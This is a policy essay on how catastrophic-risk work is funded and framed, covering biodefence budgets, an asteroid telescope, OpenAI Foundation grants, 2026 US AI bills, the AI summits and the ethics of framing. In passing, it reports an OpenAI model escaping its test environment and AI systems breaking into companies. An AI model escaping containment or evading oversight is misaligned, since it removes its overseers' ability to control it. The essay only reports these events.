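In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. The government spent about $600 million on civilian biodefence that year. By 2005 the annual figure was above $7 billion, including a large advance payment for Project BioShield, through which the government promises to buy vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market.

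Researchers now at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security tracked biodefence spending in yearly articles, beginning with a 2004 count by Ari Schuler. The articles appeared in Biosecurity and Bioterrorism, which became Health Security in 2015. In later counts they separated programmes that served only biodefence, such as BioWatch, a network of air samplers that tests for a few dangerous agents in large cities, from those that also had other uses. The programmes with other uses included infectious disease research and grants to hospitals and state health departments.

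Of the roughly $6.4 billion that Crystal Franco and Tara Kirk Sell counted for the 2012 budget, about 90% went to programmes with several uses and about 10%, or some $640 million, went to programmes that served only biodefence. The split was similar in the 2011 and 2013 budgets, and the biodefence-only share was about 12% in 2014.

| Budget year | Share for biodefence alone | Share for programmes with other uses too |
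|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 9% | about 91% |
| 2012 | about 10% | about 90% |
| 2013 | about 10% | about 90% |
| 2014 | about 12% | about 88% |

A share of a tenth looks small, but it did not fall over these four budgets, which are too few to show a longer trend. The broad programme also did well on the test above. The biodefence-only part of the 2012 budget was about as large as the whole civilian effort in 2001. A programme limited to bioterrorism might have kept more than $640 million a year for a decade after five deaths, but nothing in the history of civil defence suggests it would have kept $6 billion.

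Having a second purpose didn't stop funding from falling, however. Emergency preparedness grants to state and city health departments paid for laboratories and disease investigators that the departments used every week. Yet the grants fell from more than $900 million in 2002 to a little over $600 million by the late 2010s, a drop of about a third before adjusting for inflation. Health departments were also losing money from other sources, so by the time COVID-19 arrived they had lost much of the capacity they had gained.

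Biodefence spending doesn't always protect against catastrophe, and spending for other purposes sometimes does. Anthrax spores can kill many people who breathe them in, but the disease doesn't spread from person to person, so it can't cause a pandemic. In 2021 the New York Times reported that anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half the yearly budget of the national medical stockpile through most of the previous decade. Officials handed out tens of millions of N95 masks from the same stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them. Masks would have helped against almost any airborne virus, natural or engineered.

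A budget can therefore be spent entirely on biodefence and still drift away from the most catastrophic risks. The anthrax vaccine's manufacturer stood to gain a great deal from repeat orders and had a large lobbying operation. Restricting money to "biodefence only" would have protected funding for the vaccine but not for the masks. A better rule for catastrophic risks would be to judge a product by what it does against a new contagious virus, whatever its other uses.

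In the mid-2010s the articles also widened their scope to "health security", which added chemical and radiological threats and pandemic flu, and general preparedness for many hazards became the largest category. This suited readers who wanted to know how prepared the country was for emergencies, but it made the share spent only on biodefence harder to follow from year to year. Programmes need stable categories to detect drift.

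### An asteroid telescope that did better as protection

The Near-Earth Object Camera (NEOCam), an American project, received its main funding only after its sponsors stopped relying on its ordinary benefits to justify it. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, which are big enough to devastate a region. Telescopes on the ground could not meet the deadline. NEOCam would have searched from space in infrared, which shows dark asteroids by their heat.

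Amy Mainzer and her colleagues entered NEOCam in NASA's Discovery programme, a competition among planetary science missions, three times between the mid-2000s and 2015. Discovery panels judged what a mission would teach scientists about the solar system and gave no credit for preventing a disaster. NEOCam's catalogue of dangerous asteroids would have had some scientific value even if no asteroid ever came near, and this was its co-benefit. In January 2017 NASA chose missions to Jupiter's Trojan asteroids and to the metallic asteroid Psyche, and gave NEOCam only enough money to continue its studies.

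In 2019 a committee of the US National Academies advised NASA to build a space telescope of this kind, and said planetary defence missions should not have to compete against science missions. That September NASA announced that it would build the telescope as a planetary defence project, without another competition. The renamed NEO Surveyor received final approval in 2022, when NASA set its cost at about $1.2 billion and committed to launch it by June 2028.

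How a programme is pitched affects who judges it and which benefits they count. A school board that buys air purifiers to raise test scores will compare them with tutors and new textbooks, and if it considers only test scores, it has no reason to prefer purifiers for the protection they offer. The NEOCam telescope lost in the same way, to missions that did better on what its panel measured. It belonged in a budget meant for protection.

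The science pitch still helped. NASA paid for work on the telescope's infrared detectors after an earlier competition, and for further studies in 2017, so the design was nearly finished when the planetary defence office had money to build the telescope. It had also become much easier to convince people of the threat. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and the blast injured around 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and NASA's yearly spending on planetary defence grew from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019.

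Funding the telescope as protection didn't protect its budget either. For 2023 NASA asked for about $40 million, less than a quarter of what it had planned, because other planetary missions needed the money. Congress restored some of it, and the launch slipped by about two years. Advocates for pandemic defence should be careful with the comparison, because astronomers can estimate roughly how often a large asteroid hits by counting craters and asteroids, and Congress had written a numerical target into law. No similar record or target exists for engineered viruses.

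### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

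The OpenAI Foundation's plans were broad from the beginning. In December 2025 the Associated Press (2025) reported that it had promised $25 billion for health research and AI resilience together. The following March, board chair Bret Taylor gave the first details in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community groups. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation would also try to soften AI's effects on mental health, especially children's.

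In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, named its four areas as engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. He said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would publish them soon.

The foundation announced the sums for its other programmes between April and October. It began with more than $100 million for Alzheimer's research at six institutions (Trefethen, *AI for Alzheimer’s*). It committed an initial $250 million to work on jobs and economic security (Siddarth and Zaremba, *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*). Another $100 million went to a national health coalition that will use AI to find patients who have dropped out of treatment, starting with hepatitis C in four states (Makanju, *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*). The foundation also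 announced more than $125 million for open scientific data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). A further $50 million was shared by 163 community organisations, including a Nashville jazz workshop that wants to make its concert archive searchable (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

| Purpose | Announced in 2026 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | 33% |
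| AI resilience | more than $130 million | 17% |
| Open health data | more than $125 million | 17% |
| Alzheimer's research | more than $100 million | 13% |
| Health care, starting with hepatitis C | $100 million | 13% |
| Community groups | $50 million | 7% |
| Total | about $755 million | 100% |

Resilience therefore accounts for about a sixth of these sums, and health for more than two-fifths. The list isn't complete. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Some of the remaining $245 million or so must have gone to smaller projects, such as a $50 million partnership on city services funded jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation. Some may have gone to further resilience grants, and if all of it had, resilience would have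 received about 38% of the billion. The true share could be even higher if the foundation has not yet approved all the money for jobs.

It is harder to work out how much of the resilience money is for catastrophic risks, because the foundation hasn't published the grants. On 1 October the resilience section of the OpenAI Foundation's home page still pointed to Zaremba's June essay and didn't list recipients. On the same day the foundation published the names of all 163 community groups it had funded. The difference may be justified, since some security projects need discretion and large grants take time to negotiate. But donors and critics can't yet check what happened to most of the money for pandemics and model safety.

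One grant, $17.2 million to SecureBio, where Jeff Kaufman leads the detection project, is clearly meant to find engineered pathogens sooner. It now takes about fourteen days to get from a sewage sample or nasal swab to results that officials can act on. SecureBio will try to cut this to three days within a year, mostly by improving transport, automating laboratory work and processing data faster. It will also read 80 billion pairs of genetic fragments a week on average, and take nasal swabs in three more cities.

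If cases of a new virus double every three days, a result that arrives 11 days earlier arrives when there are only about a thirteenth as many cases. The grant also pays for what a health department interested in flu would leave out. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it had been running well below that because sequencing supplies cost so much.

This grant is about 1.7% of the $1 billion and, if it belongs to the first round of resilience grants, about 13% of that round. Depending on what is counted, the share the foundation spends on catastrophic risks could be anywhere from 1.7% to the whole resilience programme's share, minus the part for young people. That range is too wide to show whether the foundation neglects catastrophe or has made it a priority.

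The foundation has several purposes, and its breadth so far isn't mission drift, because the $25 billion promise covered health research from the outset. Most of the health spending isn't a co-benefit of protection. Research on Alzheimer's disease does nothing to stop an engineered virus, and nobody offered it as a way to win support for sewage sequencing.

If anything, the OpenAI Foundation's giving has shifted towards catastrophic risk, whose share rose from about zero in 2025 to at least 1.7% in 2026. In 2025 the foundation gave out about $41 million, nearly all of it to community groups. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* puts the first wave at $40.5 million for 208 organisations, and the Associated Press noted that few of them specialised in technology. Two years are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the first year's giving was a single small programme.

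Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought AI would benefit society mainly if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He still calls alignment critical but now considers it only one part of the work. He argues that as AI spreads across industries and countries, society will also need independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise. In June he told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that the safest possible models would still leave the problem of lost jobs, and that "there is no way to align fire." Someone who gave money to OpenAI in its first years because of alignment could fairly call this a change of purpose, though Zaremba presents it as a correction.

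The foundation's rule for choosing subjects may matter more in the long run than its first grants. Zaremba says that the four resilience areas combine large, near-term risks with immediate impact, and Taylor's update likewise favours areas where concerns are already apparent. Refuges would fail on both counts, as would plans for a virus or an AI system unlike any that people have yet worried about. A foundation could follow this rule without drifting from its mission and still never fund a measure that helps only in the rarest, worst catastrophes.

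The foundation is shorter of staff than of money. A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the $167 billion, so a grant to a jazz workshop doesn't take money from sewage sequencing the way flood planning could take a county official's time. Most of the foundation's wealth is in shares of one company, which it can't sell all at once, but it could still spend much more on both. In August it described its team as small and advertised more than 20 jobs (OpenAI Foundation). OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises the job of building its grant programme for AI safety research, which includes independent tests and ways of controlling powerful models. Until someone builds that programme, the foundation will be slower to spend money on model safety than on hospitals, which already have plenty of projects ready. That could make the tail share low even if nobody prefers everyday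 causes.

The foundation's board also now has someone to defend spending on catastrophic risks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined in September. His influence on spending should show in the next year's grants, if the foundation publishes them.

Two features of the SecureBio grant would make drift easy to spot in any programme. SecureBio may spend the money only on detection, not on the more popular parts of public health, and the main result is a number of days, which an outsider can compare with what was promised. SecureBio will also hire people to look for ways an attacker could slip past the system, so the project will measure its worst-case performance without waiting for an outbreak.

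Grants for everyday health can still attract people who work on catastrophe. Josh Morrison leads one of the health data projects, which will publish records from failed drug programmes. He is also president of 1Day Sooner, the non-profit that helped to estimate how far cleaner air could cut transmission. Open drug records may well help patients, and nothing suggests that 1Day Sooner's work on air has suffered. But when a funder this rich offers $125 million for health data and hasn't yet shown what it will spend on cleaner air, organisations that could do either have a reason to write the health proposal first.

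### Money raised on the threat itself

Some funders explicitly name catastrophe as a risk and fund work to prevent it. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, began its biosecurity work five years before COVID-19. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists human extinction among the possible outcomes the funder wants to prevent. Coefficient Giving's grants pay for affordable masks for essential workers, sequencing and research on far-UVC light. It also supported SecureBio's detection work before the OpenAI Foundation did. Without that earlier money, the foundation would have had no working system to speed up.

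Much more money of this kind came in September 2026, when OpenAI committed $1 billion to defending the computer systems that run essential services, starting in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will offer AI tools, training and technical help. The announcement followed the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI pitched the programme on the danger of attacks using AI, but it would also protect hospitals and water utilities against ordinary criminals.

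The British government followed in October with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the government will put in £100 million. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and credits for its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for the government's AI Security Institute.

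At about $1.30 to the pound, the government's own money roughly equals the OpenAI Foundation's first round of resilience grants. This is strong evidence that openly citing a biological threat can raise a great deal of money at the right moment. The companies' share is worth less than it looks, because the lab can use credits only with the companies' own models, not to pay scientists, buy sequencing machines or run a vaccine trial. The credits also cost the companies less to provide than the price they charge customers.

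The timing also limits the comparison. In 2022 a minister would have struggled to explain why a lab should watch for AI-made pathogens. By October 2026 the public had read about AI systems breaking into companies and had heard the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. Kennedy raised his shelter money in a year of similar alarm and lost most of it the next year. A fair estimate of how much money the threat alone will raise therefore needs figures from several quiet years, which nobody has yet for AI.

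The government hasn't said how long the £100 million has to last. Over five years, it would come to £20 million a year, and ministers would have to decide around 2031 whether to renew it. If there has been no attack by then, the lab's work on vaccines and treatments for ordinary diseases may be the easiest part of its record to defend.

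## What broad coalitions did when priorities conflicted

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a draft bill that came close to the kind of deal that can split a coalition of AI campaign groups. Its rules on catastrophic risk were more ambitious than those in any earlier federal proposal, but it would also have stopped states from making certain AI laws for three years. Campaigners for children, workers and consumers rely heavily on state laws.

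### What the Great American AI Act offered

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte had long wanted a national law to override state AI laws, while Trahan had favoured stricter oversight. She wrote that she decided to support the bill because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented skill at attacking computer systems.

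According to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the safety rules would have covered AI companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each company would publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Twice a year, a private auditor would check whether the plan was good enough and the company was following it. The company would have 15 days to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report an imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

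Fifty casualties is far short of extinction, but the plans also had to cover models a company used only internally and the chance that a model would get around human oversight. Everyday buyers of AI would leave out both.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would license the auditors. The draft authorised $100 million for CAISI, which has a budget of $15 million a year, according to a fact sheet from Trahan's office.

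Several states already had similar laws, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who works mainly on catastrophic risk, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the federal version would have been much stronger. In Illinois, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditing, so Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. The federal draft would have let CAISI set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke a bad auditor's licence. In California, xAI met its legal duty by publishing a cursory plan. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard for such plans.

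Bullock also found gaps in the draft. It didn't clearly say what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate, and it protected employees who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft also gave the government no power to veto a model's release.

### Which state laws would have gone

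In return, the draft barred states for three years from enforcing or passing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy. CAISI's authority would also end after three years.

According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois. California would also lose a law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another requiring watermarks on AI-generated images and sound.

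Bullock thinks the courts would have struck down far more. In an earlier case, federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, so California instead banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court overturned the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Similarly, if a state requires a chatbot not to encourage self-harm, and the company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might strike down the law for regulating development. Bullock considers this possible for Idaho's chatbot law and near certain for a Texas law that forbids developing AI to impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct.

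He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He expects that as AI becomes more dangerous, states will pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and the draft would have blocked many of them. He concluded that Congress should not pass the draft in that form, although he considered its safety rules the best so far.

### How the groups responded

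Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, began advertising in Trahan's district on 1 June, three days before the draft came out. She had already announced she was working on a bill to override state laws. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* describes the two latest advertisements, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", as part of a campaign about the risks of AI to children and civil rights. Voters could call Trahan's office or sign a petition, which had gathered more than 4,000 signatures. The petition's other backers included the youth group Encode, which Anton Leicht had praised in 2025 as a model for AI safety.

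In *The Flood*, Leicht objects that the advertisements didn't mention what the draft would do for safety. He describes one that ends with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. ARI was an important group to criticise because he regards it as the leading advocacy organisation for AI safety in Washington.

On 18 June more than 130 groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to reject the draft. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists signatories including the service workers' union SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. The groups argued that only states were enforcing anything against harm from AI, and that states had deliberately kept their few regulatory laws consistent, so companies didn't face the confusing patchwork they complained about. Demand Progress, which organised the letter,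 illustrated the danger with chatbots that had flirted with children, pornographic deepfakes of women, and AI used in decisions about health, jobs and the military.

The Alliance for Secure AI was in a more awkward position, because the draft addressed its main concern. Brendan Steinhauser, its chief executive, praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control and supported independent audits. But he opposed the draft because it would override state laws that did more to protect children and consumers. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

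Some of the allies objected to the draft bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. She said the draft traded away protections for children, civil rights and consumers "for nothing in return", so she evidently did not count audits for catastrophic risk as a return. The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union said their answer was a "hard no".

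The draft had opponents besides the advocacy groups. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort in general but disliked the audits, and the Republican congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Leicht himself thinks the draft would almost certainly have failed even without the advocacy groups' opposition.

### What became of the bill

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the six members of Congress who had backed the draft introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, describes it as a revision of the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Two important changes, according to the legislation-summary service BillTrack50, are that the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that states would keep their powers over consumer protection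 and children's safety.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on transparency about risk, audits and incident reports |
| Duration of the block | Three years | No end date |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting breaches of federal law | No route for reporting breaches of the new rules |
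| Jobs and schools | Research on job losses, teaching materials, scholarships | Left out |

The sponsors kept the rules on catastrophe and added to them, but left out the everyday provisions, which would have helped students and workers. Critics of broad coalitions usually expect legislators to drop the clause on catastrophe instead and pass the rest.

Several opponents changed their position. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" and a step in the right direction. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed it, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements. Bullock, who had wanted Congress to reject the June draft, called its successor the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Leicht thought it was worth fighting for. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, so they don't measure opinion across the whole coalition, and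 none came from the unions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic about the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. ARI also objected that the preemption of state laws would be permanent and that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a risky model.

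Neither text had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, with no later action recorded by September. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Press Releases* lists no introduction of the wider Great American AI Act up to 2 November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

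### Was it the coalition or the bill?

Leicht thinks the coalition couldn't have accepted the June draft even if it had been a good deal for AI safety. AI safety groups had joined with child safety campaigners, unions and populists in 2025 to defeat an earlier attempt to block state AI laws. That alliance was good at stopping things, but most of its members "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety". He concludes that safety groups risk behaving like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

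Leicht is more concerned about the next bill than this one. A politician who cares about dangerous AI but disagrees with the coalition about jobs or copyright may now keep quiet for fear of similar advertisements. He says he liked the draft and is biased. He also accepts that the groups made a reasonable bet that state laws and growing public concern would bring a better deal later.

The groups say they rejected the draft on its merits. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (MacKenzie), Carson objects that the draft would turn the "floor" set by state laws into a federal "ceiling". States could then no longer add protection when a new danger appears and would have to wait for Congress, which has passed very little on AI. Someone who fears only extinction could accept this argument, since the strongest existing laws on catastrophic risk came from California, New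 York and Illinois.

Bullock puts catastrophic risk first and doesn't lead a coalition, yet he agreed with the groups that the draft would do more harm than good. He worried, though, that critics who rejected the whole approach were ignoring the urgent need to give the government proper legal powers. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and Bullock thought officials would go on improvising like this until Congress acted.

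He also expected most AI safety groups to support the bill or stay neutral if its preemption covered only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced each with a stronger federal rule. The July bill came close to that, and the response was roughly what he predicted. ARI's remaining objections also suggest that it was still concerned about catastrophe. Most were about dangerous models and the gap before federal audits began, though it also feared that loose drafting could affect laws protecting patients and consumers.

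The July bill didn't test Leicht's claim properly, because the allies had little to lose from it. A better test would be a bill that took something from them without weakening protection against catastrophe. Such a bill might give the government firm power to stop dangerous models and, in return, end state rules on watermarks and summaries of training data. Artists' groups value those rules, but the rules would do almost nothing to stop an AI system escaping control. Leicht would be wrong about the safety groups if they supported that bill over the artists' objections, and right if they fought it even though their own analysts judged it good for safety.

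Before the next negotiation, groups could make the answer easier to see by publishing the terms on which they would accept preemption. ARI advertised before it had seen the final text, which fits Leicht's account but is weak evidence for it, because a group that opposed preemption for good reasons would also want to put pressure on Trahan while she was still writing.

It is too early to tell whether holding out for a better deal worked. Within seven weeks, most of the safety rules had become stronger and the threat to children's laws had receded. The escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment probably didn't cause these changes, because the news broke only in the week the bill appeared. But the improvements will protect people only if they become law. The groups will have been right to refuse the June draft if Congress passes something like the July bill, or if states use the years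 from 2027 to 2029 to pass strong laws that the draft would have blocked. If neither happens, refusing will have achieved little, though little will have been lost if the June draft was never going to pass.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a test of the opposite strategy, because their organisers named the catastrophe first and widened the subject later. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It concentrated on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and most of its opening discussions concerned misuse and loss of control. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but they weren't the reason for the meeting.

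| Summit | Support for the main text | Main subjects | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Dangers of frontier AI | Explicit warning of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust, governance | Brief reference to earlier commitments |
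| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Access, skills, development, science | General language on secure and trustworthy AI |

The agenda broadened at the Seoul AI summit, although the number of countries hardly changed. The promises on severe risk also became more precise. Sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. So the wider agenda didn't weaken the work on catastrophe, at least while the host governments still cared about it.

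Priorities changed at the Paris summit, where France invited more than a thousand people and gave most of the programme to jobs, culture, investment and public-interest AI. The final statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address national security. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke about opportunity.

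In New Delhi the Indian government built its programme around people, the planet and progress, with safety as one of seven working themes. The United States, Britain and China backed the declaration, but it was voluntary and committed them to little. AI companies also made new promises, mainly to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These promises are useful to a farmer who speaks Marathi, for example, but they wouldn't help contain a dangerous model.

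The mission drift seems to have come more from a change of hosts than from growing membership. India and France, which changed the agenda, had both attended Bletchley and signed its declaration, but as hosts they could now choose the subjects. Growing membership could still contribute, because countries with few AI researchers and no large AI companies have good reason to ask about access to chips before asking about loss of control.

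The change of government in the US explains Vance's speech and the missing American signature at the Paris summit. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his administration rejected international rules on AI. The change doesn't explain the French programme, because France had chosen its five themes during 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and Emmanuel Macron led France throughout.

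Macron's priorities probably followed a wider change in mood. In 2023 ChatGPT was new, and hundreds of researchers and executives had just signed a statement comparing the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. By early 2025 European leaders were more worried about falling behind America and China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. France also had its own AI company, Mistral, to promote. A host with these concerns could have redirected a summit of 28 countries as easily as one of a hundred.

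The mood can also swing back. The White House had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security, but after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 it ordered a voluntary programme to test new models before release. The next summit, which Switzerland is due to host in 2027, should help to show whether mood or size better explains the earlier move away from severe risks. If it has as many members as the New Delhi summit but returns to severe risks, mood was the main cause. If the public is still alarmed and the agenda stays the same, size is the better explanation.

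Meanwhile the detailed work on severe risks moved to smaller groups, which didn't need nearly 90 governments to agree on a text. A panel that governments commissioned at Bletchley, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its second international report on AI safety shortly before the New Delhi summit. Government testing institutes from about ten members formed their own network in 2024.

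### When the everyday harms were the ones to go

Britain also used the Bletchley summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute's original remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. Its supporters resembled what Andrew Critch calls a conflationary alliance, in which people unite around a word that they use to mean different things, in this case "safety".

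In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. The institute also kept its research on loss of control, and later that year it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

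The mission here drifted towards catastrophic risks, the reverse of what Leicht fears from popular movements. But the government kept some everyday harms in scope, creating a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. No part of the government backed work on bias in the same way, and the subject was awkward for ministers who wanted good relations with Washington, where the new administration associated such work with censorship. Most likely, the government kept the risks that mattered to its security departments, some catastrophic and some not.

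Ministers said the new name described more clearly what the institute already did, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Other regulators could still act on biased software under data protection and equality law, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly dropped bias from the issues the renamed institute works on.

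The United States made a similar change four months later, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would give new powers to an office that had already narrowed its purpose. A civil rights group reading the draft in June 2026 could see that the office was unlikely to spend much of its $100 million on fighting discrimination, and that some of the state laws the group relied on might disappear.

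## Is it honest to lead with a reason that is not your main one?

A civil rights group that wondered how CAISI would spend its $100 million could look up the office's published priorities, but a superintendent who hears only about sick days can't look up her visitor's reasons, because only he knows them. Whether he has treated her honestly depends on what he said, what he left out and what she would have done if she had known why he came.

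### Lying, misleading and choosing what to stress

The visitor would be lying if he said he worked on school air quality only because children miss too many lessons, when he would never have taken it up without the threat of an engineered pandemic. He would be saying something he believes to be false.

Misleading by omission is harder to pin down, because every speaker leaves things out. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), the American legal scholar Micah Schwartzman retells an old story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he replied, and rowed past them. Schwartzman calls the saint sincere, because he said only what he believed, but not candid, because he knew his answer would deceive them. The same would be true of the visitor if the superintendent asked whether this was a pandemic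 project and the visitor answered that absences cost schools a lot of money.

Choosing what to stress is a different case. The visitor can open with sick days because the woman he is meeting is responsible for attendance, and say on the second page of his leaflet that his organisation exists to guard against pandemics. She then understands his aims correctly, even if she mainly remembers the sick days.

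Schwartzman distinguishes between saying enough to avoid knowingly misleading anyone and disclosing everything relevant, both of which people call candour. He thinks judges don't owe the public full disclosure, and it would be odd to expect more from someone selling air purifiers than from a judge. Most of the dispute over co-benefit framing is therefore about whether leaving out the main reason misleads people.

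Whether it is honest depends on what the listener will assume. A shop assistant who praises a purifier without mentioning the commission deceives nobody, since customers know that shops are trying to make money. But when someone from a non-profit talks about sick children, most people will assume that the non-profit exists to help them. A non-profit that leaves out its main reason is therefore more misleading than a shop that does the same.

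### A good reason for the listener

A reason for buying something depends on what the buyer wants. The superintendent wants pupils in school, so a machine that cuts absences gives her a reason to buy it. The visitor's thoughts about engineered viruses don't change what her district would save. His motive may affect how far she should trust his figures, but she can have someone else check them.

One of Schwartzman's examples is close to this situation. A judge has two reasons for a ruling and believes either alone would be enough. He prefers one because it would develop the law in a direction he likes. His two colleagues reject that reason but accept the other, so he writes the court's opinion using only the one they accept. Schwartzman thinks the judge has done his duty, because everyone subject to the ruling can examine a reason that the judge himself considers sufficient.

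Schwartzman concludes from this that judges must publish at least one reason they believe is sufficient by itself, and must not present as their own any reason they believe is insufficient. He bases this duty on courts' power to force people to obey. An advocate has no such power over a school board, so the duty is presumably weaker there. It becomes stronger when the advocate asks a legislature for a law.

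For purifiers, the rule requires the visitor to believe that fewer sick days alone would justify the price. If he expects the purifiers to do as little for attendance here as they did in the Nebraska trial, he breaks the rule by quoting the better results from Milan, even if he quotes them accurately. The rule is hard to follow because someone who wants the purifiers installed anyway has a strong incentive to find the Milan results convincing and the Nebraska trial flawed.

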